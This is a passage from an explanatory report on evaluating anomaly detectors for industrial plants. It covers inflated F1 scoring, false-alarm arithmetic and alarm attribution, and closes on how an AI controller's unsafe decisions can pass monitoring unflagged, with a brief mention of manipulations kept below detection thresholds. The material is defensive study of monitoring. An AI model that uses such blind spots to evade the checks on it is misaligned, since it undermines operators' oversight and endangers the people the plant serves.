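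The labels, which mark the readings that belong to an attack, are also imperfect. When the attackers released SWaT's inlet valve, the label ended, but the tank stayed too full for some time. A detector that kept its alarm on until the level returned to normal would be penalized for false alarms, although an operator would want that alarm. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) counts 15 attack periods in WADI, three of which changed the readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. Any detector that learns only from normal data will struggle to find those three.

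SWaT's most serious flaw is that a single attack accounts for much of its attack data. The attackers closed a pump, and the disturbance spread through the whole plant. Koistinen and colleagues put this attack's share of all attack readings at more than 40% in one passage and about 60% in another. Outsiders can't easily check such details in other people's results, because the SWaT and WADI licences forbid researchers to share data derived from the datasets, as *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) explains.

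### How one flag came to count as a hundred

Researchers usually score a detector reading by reading. Precision is the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack or fault, and recall is the share of attack or fault readings that the detector flagged. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

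Suppose the old valve in the tank example leaks for ten hours, or 100 readings at one every six minutes, and the test recording also contains 900 normal readings. The CUSUM chart described earlier raised its alarm at the tenth reading of the leak. If the alarm stays on until the leak ends, the chart flags 91 of the 100 leak readings and no normal ones, for an F1 of 0.95. A program that flags 5% of readings at random would flag, on average, 5 readings during the leak and 45 outside it, for an F1 of 0.07.

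For years, many researchers applied a correction called point adjustment before they calculated the score. If a detector flags at least one reading inside an anomaly, point adjustment counts every reading of that anomaly as flagged. The random program has a 99.4% chance of hitting at least one of the 100 readings, and then its results look like this:

| Scoring of the random program | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
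|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by reading | 5 | 45 | 10% | 5% | 0.07 |
| After point adjustment | 100 | 45 | 69% | 100% | 0.82 |

The CUSUM chart rises only from 0.95 to 1, so most of the difference between a working detector and a random one has disappeared.

According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the inventors of point adjustment reasoned that one alarm is enough for an operator, who can then look at the data and find the rest of the anomaly. That is sensible, but the method counts one correct flag as if the program had flagged every reading in the anomaly, while it counts each false flag only once. Random guessing therefore scores very well when anomalies are long. Some attacks on SWaT last for hours, and a program that flags one reading in a thousand at random has a 97% chance of hitting an attack that lasts an hour.

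*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed the effect on real test data. On SWaT, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. About 12% of SWaT's test readings belong to attacks, so a program could also get 0.216 by flagging every reading. The paper also found that, even without point adjustment, an untrained neural network performed about as well as published detectors. Point adjustment raises the scores of genuine detectors too, from an F1 of 0.32 to 0.85 in an example illustrated in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022).

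Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Navigating the Metric Maze* describes one that allows the adjustment only if the detector flags a minimum share of the anomaly, and another that allows it only if the first flag comes early enough. With a minimum share of 20%, the random program would almost never get credit for the leak, because it flags only about 5% of the leak's readings. If it had to flag at least one of the first ten readings, it would succeed 40% of the time. According to *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), other new scores require consistency over time or give detectors more credit for covering more of the anomaly.

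In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random detectors could still get high scores under the replacement metrics. On six datasets, none from an OT test bed, they mostly could not with a single try. But when Lyu reported only the best of three tries, a random detector came within 10% of the best real one on at least a quarter of the series under the affiliation score, which rewards alarms for being close in time to an anomaly. With 41 tries, it did so on 98%. Extra tries barely changed scores based on precision and recall, or the version of point adjustment that requires a detector to flag a minimum share of each anomaly. A supplier that tries 40 settings and advertises the best one benefits from the same effect, so a buyer should ask how many settings the supplier tried.

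Generous scoring can also creep back in through tolerance. Some scores widen the stretch that counts as anomalous, so that a slightly early or late alarm still earns credit. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that the wider stretch is also easier to hit by chance, and it corrects for this on a principle familiar from other fields:

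adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score)

A detector that scores 0.76 where random guessing scores 0.69 and the maximum is 1 has an adjusted score of only about 0.2.

### Do deep networks beat simple statistics?

Learned detectors are attractive partly because engineers can build them faster than detectors based on a plant's physics and design, as *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* notes. It is less clear whether a deep network is worth the effort. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared several detectors without point adjustment, including PCA, the statistical method used earlier to check a pump against its flow meter. It also tested three neural networks: an autoencoder, which compresses the readings and then approximately reconstructs them; a convolutional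 network (CNN), which detects short patterns; and an LSTM, which retains information from earlier readings.

| Detector | F1 on SWaT | F1 on WADI | Affiliation score on SWaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| PCA | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Autoencoder | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CNN | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| LSTM | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The CNN and the LSTM beat PCA on SWaT but lose to it on WADI, and none of the F1 scores is good. In the last column, random guessing scores well above the two networks with the best F1. One possible reason is that one long attack dominates SWaT. Flagging it raises the F1 a great deal, but the affiliation score gives a long attack no more weight than a short one. A buyer who saw only one of these columns could choose the wrong product. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also reports from earlier research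 that rankings can shift substantially with the score, the tuning and the test procedure.

Simple methods also do well in other recent comparisons. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* proposes a statistical detector that calculates its score from a formula and runs without a graphics processor. On SWaT, it flagged 76.6% of attack readings. TranAD, a deep network, flagged 77.2% but with much lower precision. The statistical detector's F1 was 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, so it should be repeated independently. Wolsing, who has also designed detectors, concludes that lightweight ones work well enough to refute the belief that industrial detection needs complex methods. *Comparison of Industrial Control System Anomaly Detection Methods* (2024) found that simple methods did very well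 on attacks against a simulated autoclave, a pressurised oven used in manufacturing. Fluctuations in the surrounding conditions caused more difficulty than a shortage of attack examples.

The best published scores on SWaT differ widely, even between similar methods. *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches* reports a best score of 0.509 for its deep networks, well below the statistical formula's 0.832. It also reports nearly perfect scores on three network-traffic datasets, where attacks are easier to separate from normal data. A supplier's 99% score on network traffic is therefore weak evidence that its detector can find a leaking valve.

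An F1 score also doesn't show whether a detector was deliberately set to miss more attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes a detector with a precision of 89.7% and an F1 of 0.58 on WADI. These figures imply a recall of about 43%, so the detector missed more than half of the attack readings. On HAI, its precision of 90.1% and F1 of 0.73 imply a recall of about 62%. Some competing detectors caught far more of the attack readings on WADI but raised many more false alarms. Which is better depends on the consequences of missed attacks and wasted inspections for the plant, which F1 doesn't measure.

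### Twenty attacks caught, with an F1 of 0.03

A March 2026 study by Koistinen and colleagues shows how poorly the usual score can reflect what an operator needs. They trained the neural network described earlier using the first 80% of SWaT's normal data from 2015, used the next 10% to set the false-alarm threshold, and kept the last 10% for testing. They left the readings in order because shuffling could have leaked information about later readings into training.

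The study compared its detector with two classical methods, K-means and a support vector machine, and with a deep network, LSTM-VAE. Each of these used the threshold that gave it the highest F1. For its own detector, the study also tried the conformal threshold, which caps the false alarm rate.

| Detector and threshold | F1 | Normal readings wrongly flagged | Attacks caught, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
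| K-means, best F1 | 0.29 | 82.9% | 26 |
| Support vector machine, best F1 | 0.24 | 86.0% | 33 |
| LSTM-VAE, best F1 | 0.72 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Their network, best F1 | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 |
| Their network, conformal | 0.03 | 0.1% | 20 |

The LSTM-VAE caught two attacks but almost matched the best F1, because one attack dominates SWaT. If that attack makes up 60% of the attack readings, a detector that flagged all of it and nothing else would have 100% precision and 60% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.75.

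The last row shows the opposite case. With the conformal threshold, the detector raises an alarm when an attack disturbs the plant, then raises no more unless the disturbance grows. If it flags one reading of a 100-reading attack, its recall for that attack is 1%, and its F1 is 0.02 even with perfect precision. Point adjustment would give the same alarm a perfect score. Neither score is much use to an operator, who may need only a single prompt alarm.

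The number of attacks a detector catches is also informative only alongside its false-alarm rate. The support vector machine caught the most attacks, but it flagged 86% of normal readings, and a detector that flags so often will catch most attacks by chance. Koistinen and colleagues say that most of the studies they reviewed don't report how many attacks their detectors caught, so readers can't check for this problem.

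Wolsing illustrates the same point with two imaginary detectors. Each catches one of two attacks, and they raise the same number of false alarms, but their F1 scores are 0.31 and 0.50 because one flags more of the readings in the attack it catches. He also describes scores closer to what operators care about, such as the number of attacks caught, the number of separate false alarms, and the detection delay (the time from the start of a problem to the alarm).

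Another advantage of the conformal threshold is that it needs only normal data. Koistinen and colleagues chose the best-F1 thresholds with the help of labelled attacks, which a waterworks doesn't have. The 20 attacks detected with the conformal threshold are therefore a fairer indication of what an owner could expect, at least until the plant's normal behaviour changes.

Koistinen and colleagues also ran the detector on SWaT's network traffic. Given only records of how much data each device sent to which others, the detector wrongly flagged 88% of normal readings at the threshold with the best F1. At the conformal threshold it caught nine attacks, but the alarms pointed to the wrong PLCs, so the researchers attribute those detections to chance. Adding information from inside the messages raised the number of attacks caught to 22, and using process and network data together raised it to 26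 of 41.

Labelling accounted for some of the false alarms. Many alarms counted as false occurred right next to an attack and were related to it. Excluding them reduced the number of false alarms in the process data by 40%.

Koistinen and colleagues warn that data leakage and unsuitable sampling are common in this field and inflate results. Several of the papers they reviewed report F1 scores close to 1.0. Their own figures are lower partly because they avoided these problems, which also makes the figures a more believable guide to performance in a real plant.

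### What a small false-alarm rate amounts to

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when software takes many readings. At the three-sigma chart's rate of one in 370 readings, a plant that reads 50 independent sensors every minute gets a false alarm on average every 370 / 50 = 7.4 minutes, or about 195 times a day. In practice sensors aren't independent, so false alarms tend to come in bursts.

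Those 50 sensors produce about 13 million readings in six months. Some in industry consider even one false alarm in that time too many. To get down to one, engineers would have to widen the limit from three standard deviations to about 5.4, assuming that the readings follow a bell curve that far from the mean. A sudden shift of three standard deviations would then go unnoticed for about two hours, whereas the ordinary chart catches it after two readings on average.

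The rarity of real problems makes matters worse. Suppose a detector catches 99% of unsafe one-minute windows and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and one window in 10,000 is unsafe. In a million windows, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe windows | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe windows | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of 10,098 alarms are true, so the precision is about 1%. Ten thousand minutes is roughly a week, which means that an operator would see one real problem and a hundred false alarms every week. The general formula is:

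precision = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of windows that are unsafe, c is the share of unsafe windows that the detector catches, and f is the share of safe windows that it wrongly flags. Raising c from 99% to 100% would hardly change the precision. Reducing f from 1% to 0.1% would raise the precision to about 9%, and f would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be true.

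Raising an alarm only when two detectors both flag a window can lower f. If each wrongly flags 1% of safe windows and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag one safe window in 10,000. Both will still flag 98% of the unsafe windows, and precision rises to about 50%. The gain will be smaller in practice because real detectors share sensors, so one faulty flow meter can cause a false alarm in both. Wolsing still reports that combining detectors improved detection and reduced false alarms on test data.

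The same formula shows why precision measured on a test bed doesn't apply to a plant. Researchers attacked the SWaT test bed about nine times a day. At the threshold that maximizes F1, Koistinen and colleagues' detector has an F1 of 0.77 and wrongly flags 0.4% of normal readings. If 12% of readings belong to attacks, those figures imply that it flags about 64% of attack readings and about 96% of its flags are correct. In a plant where one reading in 10,000 is abnormal, the same detector with the same settings would have a precision below 2%. A supplier could therefore truthfully quote 96% precision for a product whose alarms would nearly all be false in such a plant.

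### Outside the test bed

Field results that report both the problems a detector caught and its false alarms are hard to find. Wolsing's review lists the neglect of selection and deployment among five issues holding the field back, and Koistinen and colleagues describe a gap between developing a model and using one in a plant. Yamanaka and colleagues tested a detector with working operators at a Japanese wastewater plant, but the trial lasted two months, which is too short to collect many real faults.

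Some of the difficulty is unavoidable, because a plant that nobody attacks provides no data on how many attacks its detector would catch. The owner can still measure the false alarm rate by running the detector silently before anyone has to respond to its alarms. If the detector raises no false alarm in 90 days, the owner can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 30 days. Confirming a rate below one in six months takes 18 months without a false alarm. To estimate the catch rate, engineers can add artificial faults to the recorded data, for instance by shifting one sensor's readings, but this tests only the faults they thought of.

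The common data sets provide no comparable evidence for AI controllers. The plants behind SWaT, WADI, HAI and BATADAL used conventional control, and the anomalies are attacks by people. None of these data sets contains decisions by an AI controller, safe or unsafe.

Some of the attacks are still useful stand-ins for an AI's bad decisions. If an AI ordered SWaT's backup pump to run alongside the main pump, it would change the flows as the attackers did, so a detector that caught the attack might also catch the AI. But many attacks on SWaT falsify a sensor reading, which then contradicts readings from the rest of the plant. When an AI makes a bad decision and the sensors are accurate, the readings agree with each other, because the pump runs at the speed the AI ordered, the flow matches the speed, and the level follows from the flow. The share of falsified sensors that a detector catches therefore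 doesn't show how well it would detect such a decision.

Researchers could build a better test with a simulator such as the Tennessee Eastman Process. They could replace its conventional control with AI controllers deliberately trained badly, for example with a reward that undervalues safety margins, and label when each controller's commands became unsafe. Until someone does this and publishes the results, suppliers' advertised detection rates only describe how well their products find intruders and faults in conventionally controlled plants.

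## Can an explained alarm lead the operator to its cause?

A detector that scores a whole plant with a single number can alert an operator to trouble, but it doesn't show where to look. An attribution for the alarm ranks the sensors and actuators, ideally with the faulty or manipulated component at the top so the operator checks it first.

This is difficult because control loops pass a disturbance on to other parts of the process. When the tank's old valve leaks, for example, the controller slows the pump, so the level and the pump speed both look unusual even though the level sensor and the pump are working properly. The leaking valve has no sensor, so it can't appear on the list.

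Researchers have tested such attributions on detectors that watch conventionally controlled plants, mostly with deliberate manipulations, because then they know the right answer.

### A test with 156 manipulations

Early studies had encouraging results but tested few attacks. In one, a short list of the components with the largest prediction errors was enough to locate eight of ten attacks on SWaT. Another tested only two. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer used 156 manipulations: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI, and 89 that they generated with the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Each manipulation temporarily replaces the value of one sensor or actuator. When an attacker changed several at once, they counted each change separately.

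They trained five detectors on normal data. Two are statistical and model each component separately. The autoregressive model predicts a value from the previous ten, and PASAD measures how far a signal has moved from its usual pattern. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU, which is a simpler relative of the LSTM) that predict the next value of every component from the last 50 readings of all components.

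The simplest attribution ranks components by the size of their residuals at the moment of the alarm and needs no explanation method. Fung and colleagues score such rankings by dividing the manipulated component's rank by the number of components, then averaging over all manipulations. Suppose a plant has 50 components and the manipulated one ranks 1st, 4th and 25th in three alarms. The average is (0.02 + 0.08 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.20, so the operator searches a fifth of the list on average. A random order would score about 0.5. One poor ranking can outweigh two good ones, as it does here, so it also helps to look at how often the manipulated component ranks first.

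| Detector | Right component first | In the first five | In the first ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.38 |
| PASAD | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.30 |
| CNN | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.19 |
| GRU | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.14 |
| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.17 |

These percentages cover only the manipulations that each detector caught. The paper gives two different counts for PASAD, 93 and 130, so that row is less certain than the others. Even with the CNN, the top-ranked component was the wrong one in about six cases out of ten. Fung and colleagues think the statistical detectors did worst because they ignore the links between components. If an attacker manipulates a pump, the flow and level that depend on it also produce large residuals.

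The researchers then adapted eight attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, and first tested them on an artificial task. They changed one input by two standard deviations and compared the network's new prediction with its old one, so that this change was the only source of error. Three methods generally ranked the changed input higher than the residuals did: SHAP; LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security software; and the saliency map, which here multiplies each input by the gradient of the total prediction error.

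The same three methods did worse than plain residuals with every neural network when applied to the 156 manipulations at the moment of the alarm. With the CNN, they scored between 0.22 and 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the residuals (lower is better). An owner who pays extra for SHAP on every alarm may therefore get a worse list than the detector already provides.

### Explaining the prediction or explaining the gap

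*Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) criticizes SHAP and LIME for explaining what a model predicted, when an operator needs to know why the observation differs from the prediction.

Suppose the tank's meters show 140 m³ per hour flowing in and 100 flowing out. Over six minutes the level should rise by 2 cm, but it rises 3 cm. With 100 in and 100 out as the baseline, SHAP attributes +2 cm to the inflow and 0 to the outflow. This correctly explains the expected 2 cm but not the extra centimetre that caused the alarm.

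Idé and colleagues instead look for the smallest correction to the inputs that would make the prediction match the observation. For a single observation, their method, likelihood compensation, looks for the corrections δ that minimise

(y − f(x + δ))² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) × Σ δᵢ² + ν × Σ |δᵢ|

Here y is the observed value, f the model, x its inputs and σ the usual size of the residuals. The penalties λ and ν keep the corrections small and limit them to a few inputs. In the tank, the prediction would match the observed value if the inflow were 160 instead of 140, or if the outflow were 80 instead of 100. The method would divide the correction between them, about 10 each. Both meters are correct, so the list contains two components that are not at fault. But the corrections add up to nearly 20 m³ per hour, which is what the valve lets in, and an engineer who knows how much water is unaccounted for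 can look for a leak of that size.

Idé and colleagues applied the method to a building's energy use and report that experts' feedback confirmed that it was useful. Fung and colleagues didn't include the method in their comparison. The objection probably doesn't explain all of their results, because their saliency map starts from the prediction error and still did worse than the residuals.

### Too early or too late

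An alarm can come after an attack has already affected many other readings. In one attack on SWaT, the attackers raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which caused the plant to shut down its reverse osmosis stage, where a membrane removes dissolved impurities. The false reading alone didn't push the GRU's total error over the threshold. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the shutdown had made many other readings drift.

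An early alarm causes a different problem. The networks and the attribution methods work on a window of 50 readings. If the alarm comes ten readings after the manipulation began, four fifths of the window is normal data. Of the 302 manipulations that the three networks caught between them, only 31 set off the alarm between 50 and 99 readings after the start, when the window is full of abnormal data and the effects have had less time to spread. For the CNN, the average ranks were:

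| Readings from start to alarm | Manipulations | Residuals | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

SHAP and the saliency map became less accurate as the anomaly's effects spread, but the residual ranking was most accurate when the alarm came late. Every method performed poorly when the alarm came early. Owners want alarms as early as possible, but the list that comes with an early alarm is the least reliable, so the software should recalculate the list as more readings arrive.

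Fung and colleagues also tried an ideal window that begins exactly when the manipulation does. LEMNA's average rank then improved from 0.25 to 0.11 with the CNN and from 0.24 to 0.08 with the GRU, and it became the best method for all three networks. In a plant, nobody knows the start time in advance. A CUSUM chart can estimate when a shift began, and that estimate might be used instead, but the study didn't test this.

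With the ideal window, LEMNA was also about as accurate for manipulations the CNN had missed as for those it had caught, whereas the residuals were much less informative for the missed ones. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest running attribution on stored data after an incident. That would help an investigation, provided something else, such as an overflow, had already revealed the incident.

### Small changes, on-off valves and slow ramps

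Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones with every method. Results also varied by type of component. With the CNN and the ideal window, LEMNA's average rank was 0.03 for continuously adjustable actuators, 0.09 for sensors and 0.29 for actuators that are only on or off. Fung and colleagues suspect the on/off actuators rank worst because the methods treat "open" and "closed" as points on a scale. Residuals worked best for sensors, with an average rank of 0.16, compared with above 0.3 for both kinds of actuator. When an attacker manipulated several components at once, LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.07 to 0.25.

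Gradual changes gave the worst results. In the simulator, the researchers moved a sensor's value by two standard deviations in three ways. They replaced it with a constant, added a constant to the real signal, or raised it slowly. They then compared the five cases that all three networks detected in every form. The CNN took an average of 200 seconds to raise an alarm for the replaced value, 694 for the added constant and 1,232 for the slow rise. LEMNA's average rank went from 0.12 to 0.42 and then to 0.55, no better than a random order. The residuals' average rank rose less, from 0.08 to 0.15.

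The result comes from only five cases, but it matters outside security because many ordinary faults, such as a sensor that slowly gets dirty, also develop gradually. The public attack recordings contain mostly large, constant manipulations, so attribution scores based on them are probably better than operators should expect in a plant.

### A combined list, and what seven practitioners thought of it

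Since residuals and attribution methods fail in different cases, Fung and colleagues combined them. They put the residual, the saliency map and LEMNA on a common scale and added them up:

score of a sensor = residual + saliency map + LEMNA

score of an actuator = residual + 2.5 × (saliency map + LEMNA)

On average, the combination located the manipulated component better than any single method, and it worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose the weight of 2.5 using the same manipulations they used to measure the gain, so the gain could be smaller in another plant.

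They also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems how useful such lists would be. Most had jobs in security or engineering, and one supervised operators of unmanned vehicles. Each person saw a sample list for an attack on SWaT and rated, from 1 to 5, how useful lists of different lengths and error rates would be. The error rate is the share of attacks in which the list omits the manipulated component.

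| Components shown, of 34 | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 (70% omitted) | 2.0 (40%) | 2.9 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.6 (50%) | 2.6 (30%) | 4.1 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.6 (40%) | 2.9 (20%) | 4.3 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.1 (30%) | 3.1 (10%) | 4.4 (5%) |

A list of all 34 names, which can't omit anything, was rated 2.4. Fung and colleagues say the high error rates roughly match those of residual ranking on SWaT with the LSTM, and the medium rates roughly match those of their combined method. The combined method could therefore offer, at best, a list of 20 names rated "moderately useful".

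The researchers conclude that operators prefer to see 10 to 20 components. The ratings suggest that people accept a long list mainly because it omits the faulty component less often. When both lists had an error rate of 10%, participants rated a list of five components 4.1 and a list of twenty 3.1. One participant wanted at most ten components with a minimal error rate, and two doubted that operators would trust a list that was often wrong.

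Three participants also complained about false alarms, which had sent their colleagues on "wild goose chases". A ranked list could make these chases worse, because a false alarm would come with the names of components to inspect. The survey doesn't cover this. It also measures opinions rather than time saved, because the participants rated hypothetical lists without looking for a fault.

### Two more favourable results

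In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) report that integrated gradients clearly beat SHAP and LIME at explaining anomalies. To set the baseline, their method groups the normal data by operating mode and compares each anomaly with the nearest normal observation. Fung and colleagues, who used the average normal value as the baseline, found that integrated gradients did no better than the simpler saliency map. The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement.

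But the two studies also measured different things. Sipple and Youssef used 406 abnormal observations from an office ventilation unit with a failing temperature sensor, and 448 from a small aircraft whose fuel pump partly failed in flight. Despite the hundreds of observations, these are only two faults. Technicians marked the measurements relevant to each diagnosis, and the researchers calculated

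error = (1/D) × Σ |share given to measurement d − correct share|

D is the number of measurements. The correct shares are equal for all relevant measurements and add up to 1, so an explanation that gave every measurement a share of 0 would have an error of 1/D, which is a useful baseline.

| Data | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | Blank explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation unit, 12 measurements | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.3% |
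| Aircraft, 16 measurements | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 6.3% |

Integrated gradients had the lowest error of the three, but on this score it was only slightly better than no explanation. The score penalises blame spread over irrelevant measurements, even if the right one ranks first, so it doesn't show how soon a technician working down the list would reach the right measurement, which the average rank does show.

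Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, address attacks on several components at once. Their software works like LIME, but the simple model that it fits also has a term for each pair of inputs:

ŷ = b + Σ wᵢ xᵢ + Σ over all pairs ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢ xⱼ

This is called a factorization machine. The weight wᵢ belongs to component i alone. Each vᵢ is a list of ten fitted numbers. Multiplying two components' lists term by term and adding the products gives the weight of that pair. The pair term can represent combinations that are unusual even though each value is ordinary, such as a fast pump with a low flow. The software ranks components by the sum of each one's own weight and its pair weights.

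Avdalović and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% over SHAP and LEMNA. That figure applies only to SWaT attacks on several components, of which the detector caught eight. The average ranks for all three tests, using the version that gives more weight to pairs, are less flattering:

| Method | SWaT, all attacks | SWaT, several components | WADI, one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
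| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| LEMNA | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The factorization machine did worse than SHAP and LEMNA over all SWaT attacks. On WADI, it put the right component first 56% of the time, compared with about 70% for each of the other two. The researchers didn't compare it with a plain residual ranking, so their results don't show whether it does better than that simpler method.

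Figures from different studies of this kind aren't directly comparable. SHAP's average rank here is almost twice as high on SWaT as on WADI with the same type of detector, so the choice of recording can matter more than the choice of method. The timing also differs. Avdalović and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 readings after the alarm, while Fung and colleagues' main comparison used the scores at the moment of the alarm.

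### When a language model describes the alarm

A ranked list such as "LIT101, MV101, P101" means little to someone who doesn't know the plant's labels. Dutta (2025), in *AXIS*, a master's dissertation at the University of Glasgow, describes software that turns the list into a short text:

1. An LSTM raises an alarm on SWaT data, and Fung and colleagues' combined method ranks the components.
2. The software takes the component at the top and calculates how its readings changed.
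3. It searches 230 documents for relevant passages. These include equipment specifications, the connections between components, and a standard catalogue of 83 techniques for attacking industrial systems.
4. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, receives the numbers and passages and writes a summary with possible causes, likely consequences and recommended actions.

Each text took about 16 seconds to generate and cost less than a tenth of a US cent. Dutta tested the software on eight attacks, chosen because the attribution had already named the right component. On a scale from 0 to 2, the texts averaged 1.9 both for describing the component's function and for naming the attack technique, but 1.25 for describing the physical consequences, which matter most to an operator. A simpler version that searched the documents without filters got the attack technique wrong more often, and in one case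 cited the wrong catalogue number without hedging.

Six acquaintances of Dutta's with little or no experience of control systems rated texts about three of the attacks. They rated the full version 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the simpler version 3.5. All the texts they saw started from a correct attribution, so the ratings don't show whether readers would notice an incorrect one.

Dutta found that an incorrect attribution can lead a language model to write a misleading explanation. An attacker had manipulated two chemical sensors to cause an overdose, but the ranking put an unrelated conductivity sensor first. The model confidently described a minor conductivity disturbance and missed the attack. When Dutta instead gave it the top three components, which included both manipulated sensors, it identified the chemical change as the main problem.

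Errors like this would not be rare. By Fung and colleagues' rough figures for the combined method with an LSTM, the manipulated component is not among the first two names in about 40% of SWaT attacks, so a text based on the first name alone would start from the wrong component at least that often. A newer language model would probably write better, but it could not discover the overdose if it received only the conductivity readings. The display should therefore show the ranked list and the readings next to the text, and the text should draw on several components.

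All of Dutta's test cases were attacks, and the software looks up attack techniques for every alarm. The results therefore don't show how it would explain a worn bearing or a false alarm. If it described a mechanical fault as a possible intrusion, the operator might call the security team instead of a mechanic.

### From the abnormal reading to the fault

Even a perfect attribution may identify only symptoms. In the office ventilation unit, the temperature sensor failed intermittently. The airflow rose far above its setpoint, the hot water valve stayed fully open and the room was too cold. A technician has to work out that a bad sensor would explain all of this. Sipple and Youssef leave that task to an expert, who uses knowledge of the equipment to find the cause after the software reports which measurements are abnormal.

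The attack recordings don't show the difference between naming a sensor and finding the cause. When an attacker replaces a sensor's value, that sensor is the cause, so naming it counts as a correct diagnosis. With an ordinary fault, the cause may be a leak, a blockage or a faulty bearing that no sensor measures.

A physical model can narrow the search, because each fault breaks some rules and leaves others intact. In the tank, the pump speed, the flow meters and the level give three checks:

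| Fault | Metered inflow matches pump speed | Level matches metered inflow and outflow | Level matches pump speed and metered outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow meter reads low | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Worn pump | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Leaking valve | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Outflow meter reads high | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The pattern distinguishes a bad inflow meter from a worn pump, although both make the flow look wrong for the pump's speed. But the leaking valve and a bad outflow meter produce the same readings, so observing them for longer would not show which is at fault. Someone has to intervene, for instance by closing a hand valve on the old filling line. If the residual then returns to zero, the leak was the cause.

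Fung and colleagues agree that operators are less likely to need attributions when a detector uses equations for the process. But writing the equations takes a strong understanding of the plant, which they assume operators lack. Gravanis and colleagues instead trained a model to recognise each type of fault directly in the simulated chemical plant. That requires examples of every fault, which Fung and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

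With an AI controller, an alarm can have causes that are not on any list of plant components. If the tank overfills because the demand forecast was wrong, all three checks hold. An attribution for the high-level alarm would list the level and perhaps the pump speed, so an operator might inspect the pump. To find the real cause, the operator also needs to see the forecast and the AI's order.

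## Which unsafe AI decisions does monitoring miss?

An AI can make a dangerous decision while every reading looks normal, and then the anomaly detector raises no alarm for the operator to investigate.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

Whether a decision is unusual depends on past records. Whether it is unsafe depends on what happens next. The tank can be in any of the four combinations:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
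|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | On an ordinary day the level is 2.0 m and the pump runs at 50%. | On an expensive winter evening the AI lets the level fall to 1.5 m, as it often does, but a storm is about to cut the power. |
| **Unusual** | A heat wave raises demand to 180 m³ per hour. The AI runs the pump at 90% and the level stays at 2.0 m. | The demand forecast is far too high. The water stands at 2.7 m and the AI still runs the pump at 53%. |

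A detector that works well flags both cases in the bottom row. The heat wave alert leads the operator to make an unnecessary check, and the bad forecast is the kind of problem the owner bought the detector to find. The detector flags neither case in the top row, although one of them could leave the town without water.

On that winter evening, power costs 200 euros per megawatt-hour, so the AI slows the pump and the tank falls from 2.0 to 1.5 m in less than three hours. The records of any winter contain many such evenings, so the detector doesn't flag this one. But there is a storm warning, which neither the AI nor the detector receives. At 1.5 m the tank holds 300 m³ instead of 400, so if the storm stops the pump, a town that uses 100 m³ per hour runs out of water after three hours instead of four. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because it would flag every expensive evening. The plant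 needs a separate rule, such as keeping the tank at 2.0 m or higher during a storm warning, and an engineer has to foresee the danger to write one.

Someone who manipulates a plant deliberately can also shape the manipulation to stay below a detector's threshold.

### How a fault becomes normal

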